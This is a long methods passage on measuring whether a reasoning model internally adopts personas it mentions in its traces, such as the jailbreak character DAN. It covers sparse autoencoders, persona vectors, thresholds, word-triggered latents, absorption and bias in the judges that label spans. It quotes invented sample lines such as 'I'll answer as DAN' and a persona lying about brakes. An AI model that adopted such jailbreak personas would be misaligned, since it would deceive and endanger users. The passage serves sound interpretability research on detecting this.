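Suppose the human labels for the 200 spans are correct, and the persona signal is high in 60 percent of the 40 adopted mentions and 10 percent of the other 160 spans, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the signal, it will be high in 20 of the 50 spans the judge marked as adopted (40 percent) and 20 of the 150 it did not (13 percent). The labelling errors alone therefore reduce the difference to 27 points.

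The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the gap between the share of real mentions among marked spans (30 of 50) and among unmarked ones (10 of 150), which is 0.53. Dividing the measured 27 points by 0.53 recovers the true 50 points. TeBlunthuis (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, recommends a similar correction using human-coded validation data, and found that communication researchers largely ignored this kind of error.

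A judge's errors can also make an association look stronger. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) reports that when language models coded interviews with refugees and their hosts, the models' mistakes varied with who was speaking, which led to misleading conclusions about the groups. A judge of traces could easily err more often in dark or violent passages, where a villain latent is high whatever the model's own persona. In the example, 16 of the 160 spans without an adopted mention have a high signal. If all 16 are among the judge's 20 false alarms, the signal is high in 68 percent of marked spans and 4 percent of unmarked ones. The apparent difference of 64 points is larger than the real one, and the simple correction would move the estimate even further from the real difference.

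Jeong and colleagues used GPT-5 to label spans, and its labels matched the human majority on 64 of 84. A classifier given only the words of a span in Qwen3-8B's traces predicted GPT-5's labels with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.94 for one that used the model's activations. Most of what the activations predicted could therefore be predicted from the vocabulary, which also influenced GPT-5's labels.

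A researcher can test for this kind of error once the judge's labels are final. Human readers label a random sample of high-signal spans and another of low-signal spans, without knowing which is which. The researcher then compares the judge's error rates in the two samples. If the rates differ, high-signal and low-signal spans need separate corrections.

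## Measuring persona activation at each token

After marking the persona mentions, a researcher can compute a persona signal at the same tokens by running the saved prompt and trace through the same model again and recording the residual stream at every position. Beckmann and Butlin note that such a rerun reproduces the original activations almost exactly. It is important to save the tokens themselves, including those for the system message and the markers around the trace, because the tokenizer may split saved text differently the second time and shift every later position.

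### Sparse autoencoders

Let *a*(*t*) be the residual stream at token *t* in the chosen layer. The SAE that Wang and colleagues used is of the TopK type, which Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, also applied to a reasoning model. In simplified notation, it has two steps:

*z*(*t*) = TopK(*E a*(*t*) + *b*)

*â*(*t*) = *D z*(*t*) + *c*

The encoder *E* gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the activation values *z*(*t*). The decoder *D* holds one direction per latent. The sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, gives *â*(*t*), a reconstruction of the original activation. The terms *b* and *c* are constant offsets. Training minimizes the squared error |*a*(*t*) − *â*(*t*)|².

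Many earlier SAEs penalised large activation values instead of using a TopK rule. Cheng and colleagues explain that this penalty makes the SAE underestimate how active its latents are, which is a drawback when measuring the size of activations.

TopK keeps only the *k* highest-scoring latents at each token and sets the rest to 0. Suppose *k* is 2, four latents score 4.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 0.2, and the persona latent is the one with 2.9. Its recorded value is 0, exactly as if it had scored 0.2. In a passage full of algebra, other latents could outscore a persona latent in this way even though the persona direction is as strong as before, so the scores from before the TopK step are worth saving as well.

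To find a persona latent, researchers run the model under two conditions that differ in persona and rank the latents by how much their average activation changes. Wang and colleagues found latent #10 by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, but contrasting prompts also work. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) contrasted instructions to be outgoing with instructions to be reserved. They averaged the model's activations before passing them through the SAE. Because the encoder sets weak scores to zero, a latent that is strongly active at only a few tokens can disappear from such an average. Encoding each token before averaging is better for a token-by-token comparison.

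Some latents found with this contrast will be responding to the wording of the instruction. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove them in *Many Are My Names*. They had Google's Gemma 3 4B reply as itself, reply as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and write stories. They discarded latents that were rarely active or about equally active in every setting. For latents measured at the boundary between turns, they also changed "You are" to "Respond as" and kept only those that stayed active.

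Steering then tests whether a latent affects what the model writes. Danilov and colleagues added latent *i*'s decoder direction *dᵢ* at every token:

*a*(*t*) ← *a*(*t*) + *α mᵢ dᵢ*

Here *mᵢ* is the latent's highest activation in their data and *α* is 2 or −2. They generated 72 steered outputs per latent from 12 prompts and divided them into six groups by the kind of prompt and the sign of *α*. They kept a latent only if a language model judged that, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 outputs showed the same effect. This left 225 of the 31,357 candidates at the middle of their three layers.

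### Persona vectors

The pipeline of Chen and colleagues (2025) uses a description of a trait to generate instructions that call for the trait, instructions that suppress it, and questions that the model should answer differently under each kind of instruction. The model answers the questions under both kinds, and a judge removes answers that didn't follow the instructions.

The amount of data varies between papers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 20 prompts with five phrasings of the instruction. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used 50 questions with five positive and five negative instructions. They kept a pair of answers only if GPT-4.1-mini scored the positive answer at 50 or more out of 100 for the trait and the negative one below 50.

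In the form that *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied to 53 traits, the persona vector is

*v* = (mean of *h*(*x*) over answers with the trait) − (mean of *h*(*x*) over answers without it)

where *h*(*x*) is the average activation over the tokens of answer *x*. Each answer contributes one average, so a long answer counts for no more than a short one. The signal at token *t* is then the projection

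*s*(*t*) = (*v* · *a*(*t*)) / |*v*|

The dot product *v* · *a*(*t*) multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by |*v*|, the length of *v*, keeps the score from depending on that length. For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and *a*(*t*) is (2, 1), the dot product is 10, the length of *v* is 5, and the score is 2.

Steering can test *v* just as it tests a latent. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5 7B along an altruism vector in a game where it could give away up to $100, and its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. Steering with their forgiveness vector raised the judge's ratings of how forgiving the answers were, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. A direction can therefore pass a steering test based on ratings of the text even if it mainly changes how the model talks. Using such a direction would seriously undermine a comparison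 with persona mentions, because both measures would then mainly reflect what the model says. The steering test should include something the model does, such as how much it gives away or whether it complies with a harmful request.

The Assistant Axis is a persona vector for the default character. Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers for each role, from five system prompts and 240 questions, and another 1,200 with no system prompt or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". A judge separated answers that fully took on the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI. The axis is the average activation for the default answers minus the average for only the fully played roles.

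They also found the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without using information about which answers came from the default assistant. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the axis was above 0.71 in all three models (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They recommend the subtraction for other models, where the main direction of variation might be different.

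A drop along the axis indicates that the model has moved away from the default assistant, but not which character it has moved toward. Lu and colleagues found that steering the models slightly away from the Assistant end made them take on assigned roles more fully. Steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical voice that no one had asked for. If a trace contains "I'll answer as DAN", a low reading on the axis could reflect DAN or many other characters, so the comparison also needs a vector or latent for the transgressive persona itself.

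### Choosing a layer

Most of these studies measure activations in the middle layers of the network or somewhat later ones. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer, and Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28. Danilov and colleagues used layers 9, 17 and 22 of 34, and left out layer 29 because steering there had little effect. Beckmann and Butlin cite other work in which steering was effective only in a narrow band of central layers.

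Herrmann and colleagues chose layers 0, 9, 23 and 31 for their four models by testing which layer gave the best combination of a strong trait and coherent text under steering. They tested only five layers per model, using four trial personas, and only one of those was among the eight in the main study. They acknowledge that choosing the layers again with the final personas could work better. At layer 0 the network has done hardly any processing, so a signal from there would probably follow the current word more than the character.

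The best layer for steering may also differ from the best layer for reading. Near the top of the network, steering has few layers left to affect, but the activation may still contain clear information about the persona. Researchers could reasonably pick the reading layer by how well the signal separates known personas in a separate set of texts. The choice has to be final before anyone compares the signal with the mentions, because otherwise a researcher could try thirty layers and report the one that happens to agree best.

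### Using an SAE on reasoning traces

An SAE can be used only at a layer for which someone has trained one. Few SAEs exist for reasoning models, and they differ in ways that affect a persona comparison. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) is sometimes a starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, but its layer-15 tool is a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but uses one shared set of latents to describe two models, here the reasoning model and its base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained SAEs on activations averaged over sentences.

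| Work | Model | Layer | Training data | Use for per-token persona signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtis and Hu | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | Ordinary chats (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | A public SAE, but needs checking on traces |
| *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* | The same model and its base model | 15 | Activations from both models | Can show which latents the two models share |
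| Cheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13 | Mathematics, with separate SAEs for outputs with and without a trace | Fits traces, but may contain few character latents |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | Several reasoning models | Six per model | 430,122 sentences from traces | Suits sentences better than single tokens |
| Danilov and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 9, 17, 22 | Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs | Per-token values, but not a reasoning model |

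The layer-19 SAE was trained on the right model but the wrong kind of text, because the chats predate reasoning models. Wang and colleagues instead changed models, training their SAE on the GPT-4o base model and applying it to chat models. They expected this to work because their fine-tuning was brief and changed the representations little, but they warn that longer training might call for crosscoders. Training a model to reason usually takes much longer than fine-tuning on 6,000 answers. Length is another concern, because they trained their SAE on 1,024-token passages and a reasoning trace can be many times as long.

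Cheng and colleagues' two SAEs, one for reasoning and one for direct answers, were trained separately, so latent 4416 in one has no particular relation to latent 4416 in the other. Anyone who wants to follow a persona from the trace into the final answer needs one SAE that covers both.

Whatever its origin, the SAE should be tested on trace tokens. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) measures reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained:

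FVU = Σ|*a*(*t*) − *â*(*t*)|² / Σ|*a*(*t*) − *ā*|²

Here *ā* is the average activation, and both sums run over all tokens in the test set. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting *ā* for every token. It is useful to compare FVU on traces with FVU on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. If FVU were 0.2 on chats and 0.5 on traces, the latents would leave out half the variation in activations on traces, compared with a fifth on chats.

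An acceptable FVU can still hide the loss of the persona, which may account for only a little of the variation. A persona vector from the same layer allows a more specific check. The activation is the reconstruction plus an error, *a*(*t*) = *â*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*), so the projections add up in the same way:

*v* · *a*(*t*) = *v* · *â*(*t*) + *v* · *ε*(*t*)

If the villain score rises around a mention in the original activations but not in the SAE's reconstruction, the rise is in the SAE's error term. In that case, a flat villain latent is not evidence that the villain persona is inactive.

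### Using vectors from answers on traces

Persona vectors also have a transfer problem. When a model wrote a reasoning trace, Herrmann and colleagues built the vector from averages over the final answer alone, then used it to measure persona activation in the trace. A final answer is usually polished and addressed to the user, while a trace may contain false starts and notes about what the user wants. Some of what distinguishes a villain's answers, such as taunting the reader, may not appear in his reasoning.

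One way to find out is to build a second vector from the trace tokens of the same outputs. If the two vectors are nearly parallel and give similar scores across new traces, using one or the other makes little difference. Otherwise, the comparison should include both results.

The second vector has a weakness too. A model told to act as a villain may spend much of its trace discussing that instruction, in sentences such as "I should respond as the villain here". The difference between the averages would then partly encode persona mentions, and the signal would rise at mentions largely because of how the vector was built. Computing the averages without sentences that mention the persona reduces this problem but probably won't eliminate it, because nearby activations carry information from the excluded sentences.

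### Which tokens to read

In Beckmann and Butlin's experiment on Qwen 3 32B, the Assistant Axis seemed to represent the user during the user's turns. The result could also mean that the axis responds to whatever text the model is processing, regardless of who wrote it. On either reading, the values over a user's message don't measure the model's persona.

A persona signal should therefore come only from tokens that the model generated. The system message, the user's turns and any text returned by tools still have to go through the network, since they affect everything after them, but their values should stay out of the averages and thresholds. Beckmann and Butlin give some further support for this. They edited stored activations only at the model's own past tokens, and its answers to twelve probing questions moved from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (the assistant) to 9 (the character that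 claimed to be conscious), so at least part of what sustains a persona seems to be stored at those tokens.

It is unclear how this rule applies inside a trace, where the model writes every token but may be repeating or discussing the user. The experiment compared whole turns, so it didn't test whether the axis switches to the user in the middle of a sentence. Researchers can use the "quoted" and "attributed" labels to analyse such spans separately.

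A comparison could also include a vector for a hostile user alongside the vector for a hostile model. If activation rises only along the user vector at "he clearly wants to hurt her", the passage is poor evidence that the model has adopted a hostile persona. Sun and Zhang made a similar distinction, building one vector for the model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expected from others. Steering with the second affected the model's predictions about another player more than steering with the first did, so the two were at least partly distinct.

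The markers that open and close a trace need separate treatment. Danilov and colleagues measured latents at the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I", because information about the speaker is likely to collect there. These positions are good for finding latents, but OpenAI's assistant latent peaks at the start of every assistant message, so including that token would give each trace a high value unrelated to its content.

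### One latent or a group

*Many Are My Names* gives a reason to doubt that a persona corresponds to one latent. Danilov and colleagues counted a latent as present in a setting if its share of activation there was at least half its largest share in any setting. The default Assistant and the four characters shared 30, 44 and 24 latents at the early, middle and late layers, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4.

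They conclude that a model playing a character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it. Latents for tone became common at the middle layer, and latents for subject matter, such as dogs or teaching, became common at the late layer. Latents that made the model behave more like the Assistant stayed active during role-play at all three layers but were absent from stories at the later two. So an adopted mention of a pirate in a trace doesn't imply that the assistant latents should fall to zero. By this measure, the model comes closest to switching personas when it narrates someone else.

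They also found latents that separate the detached Assistant from immersed role-play and storytelling, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. These latents sometimes became active when a user expressed strong emotion to the ordinary Assistant, and the replies turned theatrical even though no one had assigned a role. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Researchers could use such latents to detect that a model is in character even if they have no latent for that character. The evidence comes from short replies by small models that don't write reasoning traces, so the latents still need to be tested on traces.

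A group signal is a weighted sum of the values of several latents:

*g*(*t*) = *w*₁*z*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*z*₂(*t*) + … + *wₙzₙ*(*t*)

Courtis and Hu combined latents when steering and gave more weight to those with a larger difference between conditions. For measuring activation, equal weights may be safer, because Vetter and colleagues found that the size of a latent's shift didn't predict its effect on behaviour. The latents first need to be on a common scale, or the one with the largest values will dominate. The combined value also has to be interpretable. Wang and colleagues' sarcasm latents have related but distinct directions, so their sum is a reasonable measure of sarcasm, but adding the toxic persona latent would make a high value hard to interpret.

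A latent for dogs is likely to respond to any text about dogs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many such word-triggered latents, since training autoencoders to use few latents favours simple cues that accompany a behaviour over the behaviour itself. Using a larger group of latents does not solve this problem if most of them are triggered by words.

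### Deciding what counts as high

A persona vector's score has no natural zero. A score of 12 may be high in one layer and ordinary in another, and even a negative score can be unusually high for a particular model. The simplest correction is to subtract the average score on traces from neutral prompts, which should neither name nor suggest a persona, and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. A corrected score of 2 is then two standard deviations above the neutral average. If the persona is active in many of the traces used for the average, the average rises and those traces look less unusual than they are.

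A low score can also be hard to interpret. In Sun and Zhang's games, answers written without special instructions scored about as low on altruism as answers written under selfish instructions. The model may be selfish by default, or the vector may measure only the presence of altruism, in which case a low score doesn't indicate selfishness.

Several persona vectors together create another difficulty, because they overlap. Among Herrmann and colleagues' eight vectors, those for the solver and the verifier had an average cosine similarity of 0.75, ignoring the sign, so anything that raised one score would tend to change the other. They corrected for this by whitening:

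*s̃* = (*s* − *μ*) Σ^(−1/2)

*s* is the list of eight scores at a token, *μ* is their average over all tokens, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. After the transformation, the scores have an average of 0, equal spread and no correlation, which makes it fairer to rank the personas by score.

Whitening is less suitable for following one persona, because each score then depends on which other personas are in the set. Adding an "edgy persona" vector to a set that already contains the villain vector would remove much of what the two share, and might weaken the signal the researcher hoped to see. For a single persona, the simple correction based on neutral traces is easier to interpret. The same caution applies to the softmax scores that Herrmann and colleagues plot, which turn the personas' values into shares of a fixed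 total, so one persona's share can fall merely because another's has risen.

An SAE latent has a natural zero, but zero is often too low a threshold, especially for a context latent that is weakly active through whole documents. For either kind of signal, a threshold set at a percentile of the values on neutral traces works better. If 5 percent of neutral tokens exceed the threshold, a neutral trace of 2,000 tokens will have about 100 tokens above it, which is acceptable as long as the comparison accounts for this rate.

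Mentions, however, usually cover several tokens, so their values have to be combined. When "you" or "I" occurred several times in a sample, Danilov and colleagues took the highest value, while Herrmann and colleagues averaged over paragraphs. Taking the highest value detects a latent that is active on only one or two words, but it favours long spans. At the 5 percent threshold, if tokens were independent, a neutral span of four tokens would have a 19 percent chance of containing at least one high value, and a span of twenty would have a 64 percent chance. Neighbouring activations are not independent, so the true figures will differ, but longer spans will still have more chances to contain a high value.

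An average doesn't favour long spans the way a peak does, and it suits context latents, whose strongest values may fall on unremarkable words near the mention. However, it can dilute a brief activation. For the toxic persona latent, a sensible main measure is the average over the sentence that contains the mention, compared with sentences of similar length elsewhere. The peak can be reported beside it, with a threshold taken from neutral spans of the same length. Saving the value at every token lets researchers check whether the result depends on these choices.

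## Checking that a latent tracks the character and not the word

A latent that responds to the token "DAN" will be active at every mention of DAN, whether the model adopts the persona, quotes it or rejects it. A researcher who used this latent as the persona signal would find a perfect match between mentions and activation but learn nothing about the character, so it is important to test a latent on specially written text before using it on traces.

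The usual ways of identifying a persona latent don't show whether it tracks the character or the word. Documents about villains contain many villain words, and the outgoing and reserved answers that Courtis and Hu contrasted also differ in vocabulary. Steering doesn't show this either, because a latent for dogs could change the model's replies just by making it talk about dogs. Among the subject-matter latents that Danilov and colleagues identified, 100 percent at the early layer, 92 percent at the middle layer and 71 percent at the late layer consistently changed the ordinary Assistant's replies under steering.

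### Reasoning latents that respond to words

Ma, Liang and colleagues studied the same problem for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026). Reasoning traces contain far more words like "wait" and "let's" than other text does, so a latent for those words would be much more active on traces. Earlier researchers had found latents with this difference in activity and had concluded that they represent reasoning.

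They first selected candidate latents in the usual way. They took 1,000 texts from a set of hard mathematics problems with traces, 1,000 from a set of general questions with traces, and 1,000 ordinary web texts, all cut to 64 tokens. For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in each text and computed Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average for reasoning texts and the average for ordinary texts, divided by the standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the largest *d* for each combination of model, layer and reasoning set. The main experiments covered 14 combinations across two Gemma 3 models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

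Next, Ma and colleagues looked up the tokens on which each latent was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. The simplest method put three tokens, about 5 percent of the passage, at the start. Other methods scattered the tokens, replaced random words with them, or inserted short phrases. The researchers compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each latent by its strongest response across eight methods. A *d* of at least 0.2 counted as a response, and at least 0.8 as a strong one. Using the strongest of eight results makes finding an effect more likely, but with samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a *d* of 0.2.

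Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 percent of the latents responded, and 23 to 66 percent responded strongly. In additional experiments on two older Gemma 2 models, 43 to 56 percent responded, but only 1 to 8 percent did so strongly. These rates vary too much to assume a rate for persona latents.

In the combination with the fewest responding latents, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 measured on reasoning text. The median rose only to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text, so a few very active latents are probably much of the reason the averages are so close.

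Latents that didn't respond to inserted tokens might still respond to longer patterns of wording. Ma and colleagues gave 248 of them to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, which proposed what each latent detects and then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- A false positive is text without reasoning that raises the latent above half its highest activation on reasoning text.
- A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating reasoning passage that keeps the meaning but leaves the latent below a twentieth of that highest activation.

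Gemini wrote five of each per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three of each had worked. It then judged that none of the 248 latents tracked reasoning. One latent responded to sentences of the form "To do this, you first need to", including travel advice about reaching a ruined temple. Another responded to first-person planning, such as "First, I need to", but was inactive when Gemini wrote similar content without the first person.

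A latent like the planning latent could be mistaken for one that tracks a character. "I'll answer as DAN" is a first-person statement of intent, so a latent for such statements would be more active on adopted mentions than on quoted ones, even though it tracks no character. It would also activate on a control sentence like "I'll answer in French," which involves no character.

None of the 248 latents passed, but the test was strict. Gemini had up to 50 attempts to find three counterexamples of each kind, so failing doesn't show how often a latent is wrong on natural text. A villain latent that fails might still activate correctly on nearly all ordinary traces. Because no latent passed, it is also unclear whether a genuine one would. Some of the paraphrases arguably removed the reasoning along with the wording. One replaced a worked subtraction with a summary that begins "Solving the sticker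 problem requires basic arithmetic."

Ma and colleagues' theoretical argument that SAEs favour such cues rests on a simplified model. In it, a reasoning activation has two parts, a fixed cue such as "wait", which lies along one direction, and the behaviour itself, which varies from text to text and spreads evenly over *n* directions. An SAE that keeps only *K* latents per token easily retains a strong cue, but on average it captures at most this share of the behaviour's energy (its squared length):

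(*K* / *n*) × (2 ln(2*n*) + 2)

For *K* = 64 and *n* = 4,000, the share is about a third. The argument could apply to personas, since the single word "villain" covers many forms of villainy. It would matter less for a persona that lies mostly along one direction, and the success of steering with single persona latents suggests that some personas do.

### Selecting latents by vocabulary

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, selected latents using the words themselves. They compared traces by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten expressions that were typical of the traces, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "let me". They then scored each latent *i* by how far its activation was concentrated around these expressions:

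ReasonScore*ᵢ* = *p*ᵢ(near) × *H*ᵢ^0.7 − *p*ᵢ(elsewhere)

Here *p*ᵢ(near) is the latent's share of all latents' average activation in windows that run from two tokens before an expression to three tokens after it, and *p*ᵢ(elsewhere) is its share outside them. *H*ᵢ measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten expressions, from 0 if it is active around only one to 1 if it is equally active around all ten. If it responds equally to two, *H*ᵢ is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43 percent of its value. The score therefore removes latents for single words, but a latent for all ten expressions scores very high. The researchers chose 46 of the 200 top-scoring latents, out of 65,536, by hand as representing uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

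The persona equivalent would be to rank latents by their activation around "persona", "DAN" and "in character". These latents would be useful for predicting where the words occur, but not for testing whether the words accompany anything else, because selecting latents this way guarantees that they activate near the words.

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but selected latents by Cohen's *d*, so they didn't test the 46 latents directly. In the mathematics set, 77 of their 100 candidates responded to inserted tokens, as did 59 of 100 in the general set. Latents selected for their response to particular words are presumably at least as likely to respond to inserted tokens.

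A further experiment by Galichin and colleagues supports the view that the 46 latents track more than words. They trained an SAE on the base model, which has no reasoning training, and then continued the SAE's training in different ways. When they continued it on reasoning traces read by the base model, the SAE developed close counterparts of only 4 percent of the latents. When they continued it first on ordinary text and then on the same amount of trace text read by the reasoning model, the figure was 51 percent. Both models read the same traces, so if the latents tracked only words, the base model should have produced many more of them. However, the 46 latents originally came from the reasoning model, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their matching method can miss a latent whose direction has rotated during training.

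The evidence from steering is weaker. Steering with seven of the ten latents tested in full improved accuracy. The best raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, which is only four more of its 30 problems. Ma and colleagues object that steering with a latent for "wait" makes a model write "wait" more often, which can change its performance even if the latent represents only the word. When they steered Gemma 3 12B with three latents, accuracy never improved and sometimes fell sharply.

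Galichin and colleagues also prevented the model from writing the ten expressions. Its AIME score fell to 20.0 percent, compared with 48.6 percent when they banned random words. The expressions therefore seem to contribute to the reasoning, and Ma and colleagues agree that wording can be part of it. Persona words might also influence what follows them. If they do, a latent for the phrase "I'll answer as DAN" would be worth studying, but it couldn't show whether the phrase reflects a character that is active independently of the words.

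Their SAE may be useful for persona research even if the 46 latents are not. It was trained on half chats and half reasoning traces, so it should suit traces better than the chat-only SAE that Courtis and Hu used at the same layer. Their SAE explains 68.5 percent of the variance in activations, with an average of 86 latents active per token.

### A two-by-two test for persona latents

For personas, the equivalent test uses passages in which the name and the character vary independently. These invented passages test a "bad boy" latent:

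| | Character portrayed | Character not portrayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Name present** | "Bad boy it is, then. I'll tell her the brakes are fine and let her find out." | "No bad boy today, then. I'll tell her to get the brakes checked." |
| **Name absent** | "Short answer it is, then. I'll tell her the brakes are fine and let her find out." | "Short answer it is, then. I'll tell her to get the brakes checked." |

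The passages have the same topic, a similar length and the same first-person style, so these can't explain a difference between the cells. A real test needs perhaps fifty passages per cell, on varied topics, that refer to the character by several names and by descriptions such as "the version of me without rules". The passages must also be new, because a latent will do well on the texts a researcher used to select it.

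The researcher places each passage inside the reasoning trace after a neutral prompt and records the latent's average activation over the passage. The model might never write such text, so editing real traces is a useful further check.

The following activations are invented. Each is an average over the passages in one cell.

| Latent | Name and character | Name only | Character only | Neither | Name effect | Character effect |
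|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word latent | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Character latent | 5.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Mixed latent | 6.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The last two columns come from these formulas:

name effect = [(both − character only) + (name only − neither)] / 2

character effect = [(both − name only) + (character only − neither)] / 2

All three latents are highly active in adopted mentions, where the model both names and portrays the character, so those mentions alone aren't enough to tell the latents apart. The character latent, unlike the word latent, is suitable as a persona signal.

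Most real latents will probably be mixed, responding to both the name and the character, which makes them harder to use. The average activation here is 2.2 for the name alone and 4.0 for the character alone. If activations on single passages are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3 will wrongly flag about 21 percent of the name-only passages and miss about 16 percent of the character-only passages. Comparing adopted mentions with rejected mentions of the same name works better, because the name is present in both and its effect largely cancels out.

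Some latents will pass this test because they respond to cruelty in general. For example, Wang and colleagues report that the direction of the toxic persona latent most strongly promotes tokens related to killing, attacks and executions. The test therefore needs extra passages with violent content and no villain, such as a neutral summary of a battle. Persona vectors should have the same test, since the answers used to build them may also differ in vocabulary.

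### Latents that are silent on the name

A latent can also fail in the opposite way, by tracking the character well but having no activation on the name. Take the invented sentence "I'll play the bad boy here and lie to her", with these activations:

| I'll | play | the | bad | boy | here | and | lie | to | her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

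Reading the latent only at "bad boy" gives 0, so the researcher would record a mention without activation. The average over the whole sentence is 2.2. A window like the one Galichin and colleagues used, from two tokens before the name to three after it, gives 2.0. The latent is clearly active around this mention, and its activity on the first three words can't be a response to the name, which comes later.

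Context latents, such as those Wang and colleagues described, are likely to show this pattern. The two-by-two test should therefore average over the same stretch of text as the later comparison with traces. Otherwise a latent could pass the test on whole sentences and then seem unrelated to mentions when the researcher reads its activation only at the name.

### Splitting and absorption

The way SAEs learn latents causes further misses. As a dictionary gets larger, a broad latent often splits into several narrow ones. A "mathematics" latent, for example, might split into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". A villain latent could similarly split into comic villains, cruel soldiers and jailbreak characters such as DAN. A researcher who followed only the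 comic-villain latent would then miss most mentions of DAN.

Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a simple classifier on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. They measure each classifier's F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of the split. A persona researcher could train classifiers the same way on the two-by-two passages to recognise the portrayed character whether or not the passage names it.

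Absorption is harder to notice. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B appeared to detect words that start with "S", but it was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it supplied a similar amount of the same information. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

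This happens because SAE training rewards using few latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing the word "short" with both latents takes two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along their sum gives an equally good reconstruction with one activation of √2, about 1.41. The penalty is smaller, so training stops the general "starts with S" latent from activating on "short".

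*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to personas. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" because a new latent for the name had absorbed that word.

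A common persona name such as "DAN" could easily have its own latent too. The general villain latent would then be inactive at the tokens that name the persona, which would look like evidence that persona words are only a learned style. This is an extrapolation from letters and first names, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in larger and sparser SAEs.

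A villain persona vector *v* from the same layer can help find the missing activation. Its score on the SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from the latents, plus a constant:

*v* · *â*(*t*) = *z*₁(*t*)(*v* · *d*₁) + *z*₂(*t*)(*v* · *d*₂) + … + *v* · *c*

Suppose *v* has length 1 and the general villain latent usually contributes 6, with an alignment of 0.60 and an activation of 10. On the word "DAN" it contributes 0, but a DAN latent contributes 6, with an alignment of 0.12 and an activation of 50. Listing the largest contributions at each mention would show that the 6 came from a different latent.

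Adding the DAN latent to the signal doesn't fully solve the problem, because that latent would presumably also be active in "I should not answer as DAN" and contribute the same 6 when the model rejects the persona. When absorption occurs, it is therefore safer to leave out the tokens of the name and average over the rest of the sentence. In the "bad boy" example, this gives 2.75.

SAEs can also combine separate concepts into one latent, such as "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". A latent for a villain who names himself would be highly active only in the cell of the two-by-two test that has both the name and the character. It would closely match adopted mentions but not activate for any villain who doesn't name himself.

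Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, reduce absorption but make reconstruction slightly worse. They contain several nested dictionaries, and each smaller one has to reconstruct the activation without the latents that only the larger ones contain. A "Lily" latent that exists only in a larger dictionary can't contribute to the smallest dictionary's reconstruction, so the general latents there have to stay active on "Lily". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the method doesn't guarantee the same latents from one training run to the next, so a persona latent needs to be tested again in each new SAE.

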